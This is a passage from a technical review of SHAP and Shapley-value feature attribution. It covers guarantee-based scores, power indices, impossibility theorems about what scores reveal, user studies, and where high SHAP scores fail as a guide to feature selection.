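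The guarantee version is also harder to compute. For certain Boolean circuits, which include decision trees in a suitable form, known algorithms find exact SHAP scores in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores for these circuits is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The reason is that computing the scores would also identify the relevant features, which is itself NP-hard. The new scores are quick to compute from a complete table of inputs and outputs, but the table doubles in length with every yes/no feature.

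### Testing the new scores on trained models

Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid the exact computation with a tool called nuSHAP, which approximates in two ways. It averages over a random sample of joining orders, large enough for each estimate to be within 0.0015 of the true score with at least 98.5% probability. It also checks guarantees against a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. A set of features passes the check if every sampled input with a different prediction also differs from the input being explained in at least one of those features.

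Using real data as the sample removes the problem of the 999-year-old but creates a problem with unique values. If nobody else in the data has exactly this patient's blood pressure, blood pressure passes the check by itself, whatever the model does with it. If the same is true of every feature, they all get equal scores, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of a patient who can be identified by any single measurement. nuSHAP's definition lets users count nearby values as equal, but they must again decide how near is near enough. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not fully reflect the model if the sample is poor.

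They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using 50 predictions from each except MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where they used 20. nuSHAP used the samples that the SHAP software had drawn. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature in each ranking, then the top two, and so on up to the top five. Each comparison has half the weight of the one before. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues reports the same results.

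The last column below gives the average overlap that two random rankings would have, calculated from the number of features:

| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap with SHAP scores | Mean overlap with absolute SHAP scores | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
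| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

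Both papers conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That is a fair description of the MNIST results, but it is too strong for the other ten datasets, where the mean overlap is higher than for random rankings. On iris, it is close to the maximum.

The weights of the five comparisons add up to only about 0.97, or 0.94 for the four features of iris, so even identical rankings would apparently score no higher. This would explain why the overlap never reaches 1, which Marques-Silva and colleagues find surprising. The best single results are 0.97 on corral and mux6 and 0.94 on iris, which suggests that the two tools sometimes agree completely.

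SHAP and nuSHAP disagree about many predictions, especially in models with many features. Marques-Silva and colleagues treat this as evidence that SHAP's rankings are misleading, and the 2026 overview calls for reassessing the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Both positions assume that nuSHAP's ranking is correct, which is the point in dispute. An independent test would have to check, for instance, whether people predict the model's behaviour better with one set of scores than with the other.

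nuSHAP is fast enough for practical use. It took an average of 49 seconds per prediction on MNIST, compared with 281 for the SHAP software, though it was slower on five of the smaller datasets. These times may flatter nuSHAP because it used samples that the other tool had already drawn.

### Features as voters

The new value function makes an explanation work like a vote. A set of features wins if it guarantees the prediction, and a feature is critical if a winning set would lose without it. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a committee member's power by the member's chance of being critical in this sense, and their index is the Shapley value of the voting game. For features, nuSHAP estimates the same index.

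Political scientists and game theorists have proposed many other power indices, and some were already in the literature on explanations. In 2023 Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey introduced formal feature attribution, which scores features by their occurrence in abductive explanations. Gagan Biradar and colleagues took an axiomatic approach to the problem in a 2024 paper. Under one of their axioms, minimal monotonicity, feature i must not score higher than feature j if every abductive explanation containing i also contains j. SHAP scores violate this axiom in the regression tree, where x₂ scores higher than x₁ even though no abductive explanation contains x₂.

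Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, show that these proposals correspond to three existing indices:

- Holler–Packel: the share of all abductive explanations that contain the feature.
- Deegan–Packel: every abductive explanation gets an equal share of the credit and divides it equally among its features.
- Responsibility: 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature.

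The first two correspond to the two variants of formal feature attribution, and Biradar and colleagues studied all three.

Létoffé and colleagues use examples to criticise two of the indices. In the first example, feature 1 guarantees the prediction by itself. The only other abductive explanations are two sets of five features, both of which include features 2 to 5. The Holler–Packel index ranks features 2 to 5 above feature 1 only because they occur in two explanations instead of one.

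In the second example, features 1 and 8 form one abductive explanation, and ten more each consist of feature 2 and two other features. The Responsibility index ranks feature 1 above feature 2 because it depends only on the size of the smallest explanation containing each feature, not on how many explanations contain it.

The next table applies all the indices to both examples and to the AND and OR models. It includes the Banzhaf index, which is the proportion of sets of other features to which adding the feature would complete a guarantee:

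| Index | AND, each feature | OR, each feature | First example: features 1, 2 | Second example: features 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.91 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.33, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.30 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.33 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.81, 0.04 | 0.19, 0.36 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.61 |

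Only the two indices that Létoffé and colleagues criticise give AND and OR different scores. Holler–Packel gives higher scores to AND, where both features are needed, and Responsibility gives higher scores to OR, where either feature is enough. Whether to favour necessary or sufficient features depends on the purpose of the explanation. An applicant who wants to reverse a refusal needs to know which features would have to change, while an auditor may want to know which facts were enough for the decision.

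The five indices share some of the new value function's limits. They all start from sets of features that guarantee the prediction, so they give evidence against it a score of zero and give even an unlikely exception full weight. Computing Holler–Packel, Deegan–Packel and Responsibility requires only the minimal sets, while Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf may also require exponentially many larger ones. Listing the minimal sets can itself be slow, and in 2024 Yu and colleagues published a method for approximating formal feature attribution.

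Létoffé and colleagues compare 11 scores against nine properties. They regard two as mandatory: a score must not depend on the class labels, and it must be zero for irrelevant features and only for them. The usual SHAP score has neither property. The Shapley–Shubik score is the only one with all nine, and Banzhaf misses only efficiency. But four of the nine are Shapley's own axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four in every game. This choice of properties therefore favours Shapley–Shubik, and a reader who doubts that efficiency or symmetry suits explanations has little reason to accept the result.

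## What can be inferred about a model from its scores

Another way to judge the axioms is by what people can learn from scores that satisfy them. A refused loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether the model responds to sex at all.

Kumar and colleagues show how a score can mislead the applicant. Their model has a single feature x, which has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

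f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The model's average output is 0 and its output for a person with x = 1 is 2, so x scores +2. This is the model's highest possible output, so any change in x would lower it. But the person might conclude from the score that a high x has helped and that a higher one would help more.

With only one feature, efficiency alone determines the score, which is the output minus the average output. People with x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 both get an output of 1.75, and because the average is 0, both get a score of 1.75. But a slightly higher x would raise the first person's output, while a slightly lower x would raise the second's.

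Comparing the applicant with someone who got the desired outcome doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the earlier bank, which approves only people with a high income and low debts, compares a refused applicant who has neither with an approved one who has both. Income and debt score −1/2 each, but improving either one alone would still lead to a refusal. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of changing one feature is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. For income, the two contributions are −1 and 0, and the applicant needs to know the 0, which is the effect of improving income alone.

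### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. They imagine a user who wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a particular input, such as whether the output rises or falls as income changes by up to some amount δ. The user sees only the scores, and may apply any rule to them to reach a verdict, including one that involves tossing a coin. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

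- Specificity: the lowest probability of a correct verdict among all models with the first behaviour.
- Sensitivity: the lowest probability of a correct verdict among all models with the second behaviour.

A user who ignores the scores and says "falls" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. These two rates add up to 1 however often the user says "falls". The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can have a higher total if the attribution method is complete and linear.

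A method is "complete" if it satisfies efficiency, measured from the average output over a baseline distribution. "Linear" has a narrower meaning than in Shapley's theorem: if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. With an interventional value function, this condition follows from Shapley's efficiency, linearity and dummy axioms. The theorem doesn't require symmetry, so it also covers Integrated Gradients and rules that divide joint dividends unequally.

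The theorem also requires the baseline distribution to include some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include models that have either behaviour within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, its actual value is 0, and the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls between −0.2 and 0.2. Here are two possible models:

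| Range of x | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | x | −x |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 − 6.25(x − 0.2) | −0.2 − 6.25(x − 0.2) |

Both models output 0 at x = 0 and have an average output of −1, so x scores 1 in both. A rule that answers "rising" with probability 70% when the score is 1 is right 70% of the time about the first model and 30% about the second. Replacing 6.25 with 12.5 changes both scores to 2, and replacing it with 0 changes them to 0, without affecting either model near the input. Any score is therefore compatible with either behaviour.

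These models use only one feature, so the way the Shapley value divides joint effects cannot be the cause. Limiting how steep a model can be does not help either, since both models score 0 when they are flat outside the range.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept the objection that any short summary must sometimes describe two different models in the same way, but stress that the two models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A rule that fails for a few contrived models might still work for most models that people train.

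Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often a score has the wrong sign, meaning the opposite sign to the output's slope, when the model is picked at random. One example is the model ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and, over the baseline, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is a/4 − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate between 25% and 50% for a family of such models. However, their proof assumes that x averages 0, a condition missing from their statement of the result. If the baseline is instead the single value 0.8, the error rate for this example is only about 2%.

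### Experiments with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether scores are more useful for networks trained on real data. They used three image datasets and five tabular ones, including credit approvals and the origins of wines. On each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and computed scores for 20 test cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output at 20 points.

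They asked two questions about each feature. The first concerned recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a better outcome. It was whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and they predicted "yes" if the score was above a threshold. The second was whether the output is sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than in 80% of comparable cases. They predicted "yes" if the score's absolute value was above a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds for each question.

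SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, LIME, the gradient (the output's rate of change at the input) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby inputs) sometimes did much better. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near the input. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing. The results were similar whether the features moved by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range.

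The recourse results are weaker evidence than they appear. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by its difference from the average, so a positive score for a below-average income means that raising income would lower the output. The researchers' rule would predict the opposite. Because the rule would be right only for above-average values, its predictions would look like guesses, even though anyone who knows the averages can work out the coefficients from the scores.

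This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its mean, since no value is below the minimum. The theorem is unaffected, because it allows rules that use the feature's value. The experiment remains relevant to practice, since Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that interprets scores in much the same way. The objection is weaker for the sensitivity question, where only the size of the score matters.

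### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can instead simply raise the income and look at the output to find out whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such runs will detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. If the output changes noticeably at some point, the limit ensures that it also changes at nearby points, so random trials will eventually find the change.

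Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output when the feature moves by up to 5%. According to their formula, five runs detect such a change 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90%. That is still fewer than the SHAP estimates in their tabular experiments would need, which is about 50,000 runs per prediction (500 coalitions times 100 reference cases).

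Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer the sensitivity question perfectly if the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

Before running the model to test a feature's effect, the user must decide which feature to change, by how much, and what size of effect matters. An applicant who receives only a printed list of scores cannot run the model, yet is the person who most needs the scores to be informative.

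### Simple models and nearby baselines

The theorem would not apply if the user knew that the model was simple, for example linear. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) investigates how simple a model has to be. It starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that make the observed prediction. An explanation is "informative" if it leaves a less complex set of possible models, where a set's complexity is how well its models can fit random labels.

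By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The interventional scores at a given input depend only on the overall average output and the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can fit any finite sample with regions so small that they contain none of these cases. Its other branches can then produce whatever scores are required. The scores therefore don't limit what the tree might output for the sample.

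SHAP scores are informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth, if the sample is large enough. A tree that needs all its branches to fit the sample has none left to adjust its average output. By the efficiency axiom, the average output equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores, so knowing the scores and the prediction rules out some of these trees. But this argument uses only the sum of the scores, so it doesn't show that the individual scores are useful. Telling the user the average output would have been informative in the same way.

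The definition of informativeness can also be too strict. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative for additive models of deep trees, with one tree per feature. In such a model, a feature's score is exactly its tree's output minus that tree's average output. The score correctly describes the feature's contribution at a given input, even though it doesn't show what the tree would output for a different value of the feature.

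They propose that developers either disclose how simple or stable a model is, or guarantee that the explanation changes little for nearby inputs. They prove that the second option works for gradients but not for SHAP scores. They also find it hard to imagine that current methods could meet the requirements of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

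Another way around the theorem is to choose a baseline close to the input. In the quadratic model, the output at x = 1.2 is 1.96. With a baseline of 1.2, a person with x = 1 gets a score of 0.04, which correctly shows that moving to 1.2 would lower the output by that amount. However, computing this score requires running the model at 1 and at 1.2, which is the same as comparing the model's outputs directly. If several features differ from the baseline, the scores again divide their joint effects among them, as with the refused applicant.

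### Conclusions about the data

Even when scores describe a model correctly, they can mislead people about the data. Suppose a model predicts the weight of a parcel's contents by subtracting the weight of the packaging from the total. The weight of the packaging has no statistical association with the weight of the contents. If a parcel's packaging is 300 grams heavier than average, the interventional score for packaging weight is −300 grams. A reader might wrongly conclude that parcels with heavy packaging tend to have light contents.

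Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, with either kind of value function, among many methods that give these variables nonzero scores. This is a fault only if people read the scores as facts about the data, since the model does use the weight of the packaging.

Rankings are also hard to interpret when features are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models can then rely on different features, so one may rank income above wealth while another reverses the order. If retraining reverses the order, a faithful ranking has to change, because a fixed ranking would be wrong about at least one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this conflict in a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. The top-scoring feature may therefore depend on which model the developer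 happened to train.

### What people conclude in practice

Early studies suggested that people often misread SHAP scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others, which found no evidence that the scores helped users judge whether predictions were correct. In a 2020 study by Kaur and others, many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP software but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

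More recent research gives a better idea of how people use the scores. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting the output of a model with five features. Everyone who saw positive and negative scores settled on adding up the bars for and against each answer, often looking only at the largest. In a second study of 335 people online, those who saw such scores, from either SHAP or LIME, predicted the model's output significantly better than those who saw no explanation.

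This is the best evidence here for efficiency, because adding up the bars works only if the scores sum to something meaningful. But the scores were computed from the output that participants had to predict, so adding them up partly recovers an answer the explanation already contains. People trained with explanations still did better once the scores were hidden, so they had learned something about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict the effect of changing a feature.

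Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied decisions instead of predictions about the model. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases such as credit applications and financial transactions. They always saw the model's risk score, and in most conditions also one of eight kinds of Shapley scores, which differed only in how they filled in the unknown features. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means a higher chance of a correct decision, more confidence or greater clarity:

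| Source of the unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean of every feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| All possible values, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real values, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Cases that resemble the known values | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
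| Altered cases with a chosen output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

Accuracy and confidence are compared with having no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation. None of the eight explanations reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn could lead analysts to trust a model too much. They describe the rise in confidence as consistent, although for two of the eight it was close to zero or well within the margin of error.

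The results for accuracy are also imprecise. For the scores based on similar cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so these scores could moderately help or harm accuracy. Because participants were judging risk, the study doesn't show whether they understood the model any better.

Experts also disagree. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the EU's data protection law, one participant thought that SHAP plots make the model understandable, while two thought they could mislead. Another comment was that customers could use the scores to contest a decision without understanding them, because they would "know where to further inquire". The impossibility theorem does not rule out this use, which is more modest than predicting what the model would do.

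## Feature selection: why high scores do not pick the best features

Developers also use SHAP scores for feature selection, which means deciding which features a model needs. The reasons for limiting features are mostly practical, since extra features can be expensive to measure, slow down training and make a model harder to understand. A clinic, for instance, may be able to afford only three of twenty diagnostic tests. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual form of the problem as finding the most useful set of at most k features, where usefulness is typically the accuracy of a model that uses only those features.

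Trying every set is rarely feasible. With 30 features there are 142,506 sets of five, and each requires its own model. The common shortcut is to score every feature once and keep the k with the highest scores. Developers get a single SHAP score per feature for a whole dataset by averaging the absolute values of that feature's scores over many cases. The lung-cancer study *Multi-Platform Transcriptomic Classification of LUAD Driver Mutation Subtypes via Heterogeneous Ensemble Learning* reduced its data to 500 genes this way.

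Shapley's axioms are about dividing a total among all the players in a cooperative game, and a good division need not reveal which players are unnecessary. Some users nevertheless think that game theory makes high scores a reliable way to select features. *Rational Design of Single-Phase High-Entropy Oxides via Large Language Model Data Mining*, a materials-science paper, says that SHAP has "greater potential to identify an optimal set of features" than other methods because it treats features as players in such a game.

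### The average model and the best model

For feature selection, v(S) is usually the performance of a model that has only the features in S. The Shapley value averages what a feature adds to all these models, including many that nobody would choose. Fryer and colleagues use two small games to show why this matters:

| Features in the model | Taxicab game | Secret-holder game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
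| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 7 |
| All | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley values of 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 4 |

In the taxicab game, three passengers live along the same road, and the fare depends on the most distant home. The Shapley value splits the cost of each stretch equally among the passengers who travel it. All three share the first 3 of the fare, passengers 2 and 3 share the next 4, and passenger 3 pays the last 3 alone. They therefore pay 1, 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

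The passengers might find this fair, but a model with feature 3 doesn't need the other two. Features 1 and 2 get their scores entirely from models that lack feature 3.

The ranking still correctly puts feature 3 first, but it can pick the wrong set when someone keeps more than one feature. Suppose a fourth feature adds 2 to every set. By the linearity and dummy axioms, the other scores stay the same and the new feature scores 2. The two highest-scoring features are then 3 and 2, which together achieve 10, while features 3 and 4 would achieve 12.

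Efficiency and additivity, to which Fryer and colleagues attribute the averaging, don't produce the bad scores on their own. The fixed-order rule, which violates only symmetry, gives scores of 0, 0 and 10 if feature 3 joins first, then 2, then 1. Symmetry excludes these scores because all three features are interchangeable for the first 3 points.

### When extra features lower performance

The efficiency axiom causes a separate problem if adding features can make a model worse. Statisticians often use performance measures that subtract a penalty for each feature, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. Fryer and colleagues point out that the scores then add up to the value of the full model, which may be well below the value of the best model.

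In the taxicab game, a penalty of 2 per feature lowers the scores to −1, 1 and 4. These add up to 4, the value of the full model, but feature 3 alone is worth 8. Keeping every feature with a positive score would leave features 2 and 3, which together are worth only 6.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires knowing the value of every set of features. Fryer and colleagues note that anyone with those values can look up the best set without using the scores.

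### A feature that only helps others

In the secret-holder game, feature 1 is worth 0 alone but raises any set that contains another feature to 10. Features 2 and 3 are substitutes, worth 7 separately and 7 together. Feature 1 adds 0 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second or third, so it scores 2. Features 2 and 3 split the remaining 8 and score 4 each. Keeping the two highest-scoring features therefore gives a model worth 7, although feature 1 with either of the others would give 10.

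Symmetry contributes to this failure by giving the two substitutes equal scores, so either both outrank feature 1 or neither does, even though a good pair needs only one of them. The failure also comes from the weight of one third on what each feature adds to the empty set. Without that term, feature 1 would rank first, with an average of 3 against 2.5 for each of the others. Fryer and colleagues trace both effects to the balanced contributions property.

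The same failure occurs in data, though not often. Fryer and colleagues simulated 6,561 datasets in which features 2 and 3 affect the outcome directly and feature 1 only changes the size of their effects. The wrong pair scored highest only in narrow bands, where the interactions were slightly stronger than the direct effects. In one such dataset the Shapley values were 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51, so the ranking was wrong by a very small margin. The gap was much larger in the mean absolute SHAP scores, which were 0.97 for feature 1 and about 1.5 for each of the others.

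### A by-product that outranks the direct predictors

More commonly, one feature summarises several others imperfectly. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) judges selections by the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about the target, so no other feature can improve a model that already has them.

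In their example, three independent features with equal variance add up to the target, apart from some random noise. A fourth feature, Z, is the sum of the same three features plus noise of its own. The three direct predictors form the Markov boundary, and Z is a by-product. With R² as the value function, Z contributes the following:

| Direct predictors in the model | R² without Z | R² with Z | Contribution of Z |
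|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so Z scores 0.26. The rest of the 0.75 is split among the direct predictors, at 0.16 each. Keeping the top three features therefore selects Z and two direct predictors, which gives an R² of 0.625 instead of 0.75.

Fryer and colleagues repeated the example with a million simulated cases and boosted decision trees. The mean absolute SHAP score was 1.4 for Z and 1.1 for each direct predictor, so the top three again included Z.

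They also tried SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020. Its value function measures how much a set of features reduces the model's loss, or average prediction error, and SAGE scores are the Shapley values of that function. Z scored 1 and each direct predictor scored 4, so the features in the Markov boundary ranked highest.

SAGE probably succeeds here more because of how it fills in unknown features than because it uses the loss. The best possible model just adds up the direct predictors. For this model, with squared error as the loss, an interventional value function gives SAGE scores of 4 for each direct predictor and 0 for Z, close to the reported figures. With a conditional value function, the game is the R² game multiplied by 16, so Z would come first again. The model's mean absolute SHAP scores depend on the same choice. They are 0 for Z and 1.6 for each direct predictor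 in the interventional case, and about 1.21 for Z and 1.15 for each direct predictor in the conditional case.

Even SAGE's ranking selects the best set only when that set has three features. The best single feature is Z, with an R² of 0.563 compared with 0.25 for a direct predictor, and the best pair is Z with any one of the others. But the best set of three leaves Z out, so no method that ranks features once and keeps the top k can find the best set of every size, whatever axioms it satisfies.

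Ma and Tourani's other example has the same structure. A feature C with four possible values determines two yes/no features, A and B, with 95% reliability each, and the target mostly depends on whether A and B agree. C alone predicts the target correctly 82% of the time, C with either A or B 86%, and A and B together 90%. With accuracy as the value function, C has a Shapley value of 0.22, more than A and B combined (0.09 each). Mean absolute SHAP scores also rank C first, with 1.43 against 0.50 and 0.40. SAGE gives about 0.08 each to A and B and almost nothing to C.

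SAGE fails on the secret-holder data. It gives feature 1 the lowest score, 4.6, and the other two features 5.8 and 5.9, even though feature 1 belongs to both of the best pairs.

Ma and Tourani also prove a result in favour of the Shapley value. If one feature alone makes another redundant, but not the other way round, the first is more informative and gets the higher score. The by-product can still outrank the direct predictors because it becomes redundant only when all three of them are known.

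### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores each feature by its smallest marginal contribution instead of averaging them all. In the taxicab game the scores are 0, 0 and 3, so only feature 3 remains. In the by-product example, Z gets 0 and each direct predictor gets about 0.02, its contribution when only Z is already in the model.

They prove that the minimum is zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to all the others together. The proof assumes that if a feature adds nothing to one set, it also adds nothing to any larger set. The secret holder violates this condition, since it adds nothing to the empty set but 3 to every other set. Each substitute adds nothing once the other is present, so all three features get 0. A developer who dropped them all would lose the entire 10. Leave-one-out scores, which measure only what the full model loses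 without each feature, would be 3, 0 and 0, but feature 1 alone is worth nothing.

Zheng and Raskutti tested their method on four kinds of simulated data with 20 features each. It generally selected features more accurately than three established methods and was more stable across simulations than two of them. The comparison did not include the usual SHAP procedure, so it doesn't show how much taking the minimum improves on taking the average in practice.

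### When a low score makes a feature safe to drop

Some developers use SHAP scores only to remove the lowest-scoring features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues investigate when this is sound. Their ring example showed that a score of 0 for every real case does not guarantee that a feature is safe to remove, so they recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores.

A more practical theorem covers scores that are small but not exactly zero. Suppose the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP score is at most ε. If the scores are computed from the shuffled data and averaged over it, there is a function that does not use that feature and whose mean squared difference from the model is less than d²ε.

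With ten features and a mean score of 0.0001, the bound d²ε is 0.01, so the output typically differs by at most 0.1. The guarantee weakens quickly as either number grows. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the theorem is useful only if d²ε is below that. This requires a mean score under 0.0025 for 10 features and under 0.000025 for 100.

The theorem also measures the difference on the shuffled data, so it could be larger on real cases if they make up only a small part of that data.

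A version of the theorem applies directly to KernelSHAP, the sampling method in the SHAP software, with an extra error term for the limited sample. This version holds even if KernelSHAP estimates the true SHAP scores badly. Developers can use the existing software as long as they shuffle the columns before running it.

The guarantee covers only low scores, so a feature with a high score may still be unnecessary. If a model averages two copies of the same coin toss, both copies get substantial scores, but a retrained model would need only one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make the existing practice of removing features by SHAP score sound. They do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this, because better methods exist. They list ten recent scientific papers that use mean absolute SHAP scores, including one that chose 4 of 32 features of wastewater treatment plants for closer study.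 They observe that scientists are usually careful about discarding features based on these scores.

### Results on real datasets

In practice, SHAP-based selection often works reasonably well. *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* (2025) compares 14 methods on four datasets. Keeping the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP scores gave the best results for detecting spam and classifying cancer samples, but not for identifying the genre of a text or interpreting radar signals. One variant is designed to avoid the averaging and symmetry problems by ignoring contributions from unselected features, but it did not beat the simple procedure on the cancer data. A method that tries to find the Markov boundary directly was not the best on any dataset.

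Redundancy in real data may explain why the theoretical failures have so little effect in practice. In the spam data, the 1,000 words chosen with SHAP overlapped by at most about 50% with those chosen by any other method, yet most methods performed similarly. When many different sets are almost equally good, a procedure can miss the best one and still perform nearly as well. *ReSHAPe* (2026) reports a similar result for medical images, where removing correlated features before the SHAP step typically changed a combined measure of precision and recall by less than 0.03.

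The results also depend on the game and the task. *Strategic inputs* (2025) compares ShapG, a Shapley-based method, with permutation importance, which measures how much performance drops when one column is shuffled. When the researchers kept the top 80% of features, both methods performed well on five classification datasets, but ShapG was less reliable on five regression datasets. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) uses a different game, in which v measures the statistical dependence between a set of features and the target. Selecting features using the resulting scores worked better than HSICLasso, a specialised selection method, on five of seven datasets.

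Sampling error is a separate problem, and it can be reduced. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) provides algorithms that correctly identify the k highest-scoring features with a chosen probability. In the by-product example, such an algorithm could confirm that Z is among the top three features by mean absolute SHAP score, but the direct predictors would still make a better model.

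The largest recent benchmark, by Schäfer and colleagues, tested 15 methods on 71 real datasets with five kinds of model, but did not include SHAP. Importance scores from decision trees and random forests gave some of the best predictions. The most balanced choice overall was the F-test, a fast statistical test of each feature's own relationship with the target. Methods that search for good sets of features were slow and performed poorly under a limit of one hour per selection, even though one such method, adding the most helpful feature at each step, would solve both of Fryer's games. The F-test would miss the secret holder because that feature has no average effect of its own. The F-test's success on real data suggests that failing such a game is weak evidence against a selection method, including SHAP.

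## Axioms for global importance

Some people rank features without wanting to drop any. For example, a biologist may train a model on gene measurements just to find out which genes are linked to a disease. If two genes carry the same information, the biologist wants to know about both, even though a developer choosing features for a model would need only one.

### From one prediction to the world

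Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give a typical user for each use of importance scores. A customer who was refused credit wants to understand one prediction. An engineer checking a model for faults wants to understand its overall behaviour. A scientist wants to learn how features are related to an outcome in the world and uses the model only as a tool for this.

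One could describe a model overall by averaging each feature's Shapley values over many cases. By linearity, these averages are the Shapley values of the average game, so they satisfy all four axioms. With a conditional value function, however, the average of v(S) over all cases is the model's mean output for every S, so each feature's positive and negative values cancel and average 0. Mean absolute SHAP scores avoid this cancellation but satisfy only symmetry and dummy. SAGE satisfies all four axioms because its scores are the Shapley values of a different game, based on the model's error.

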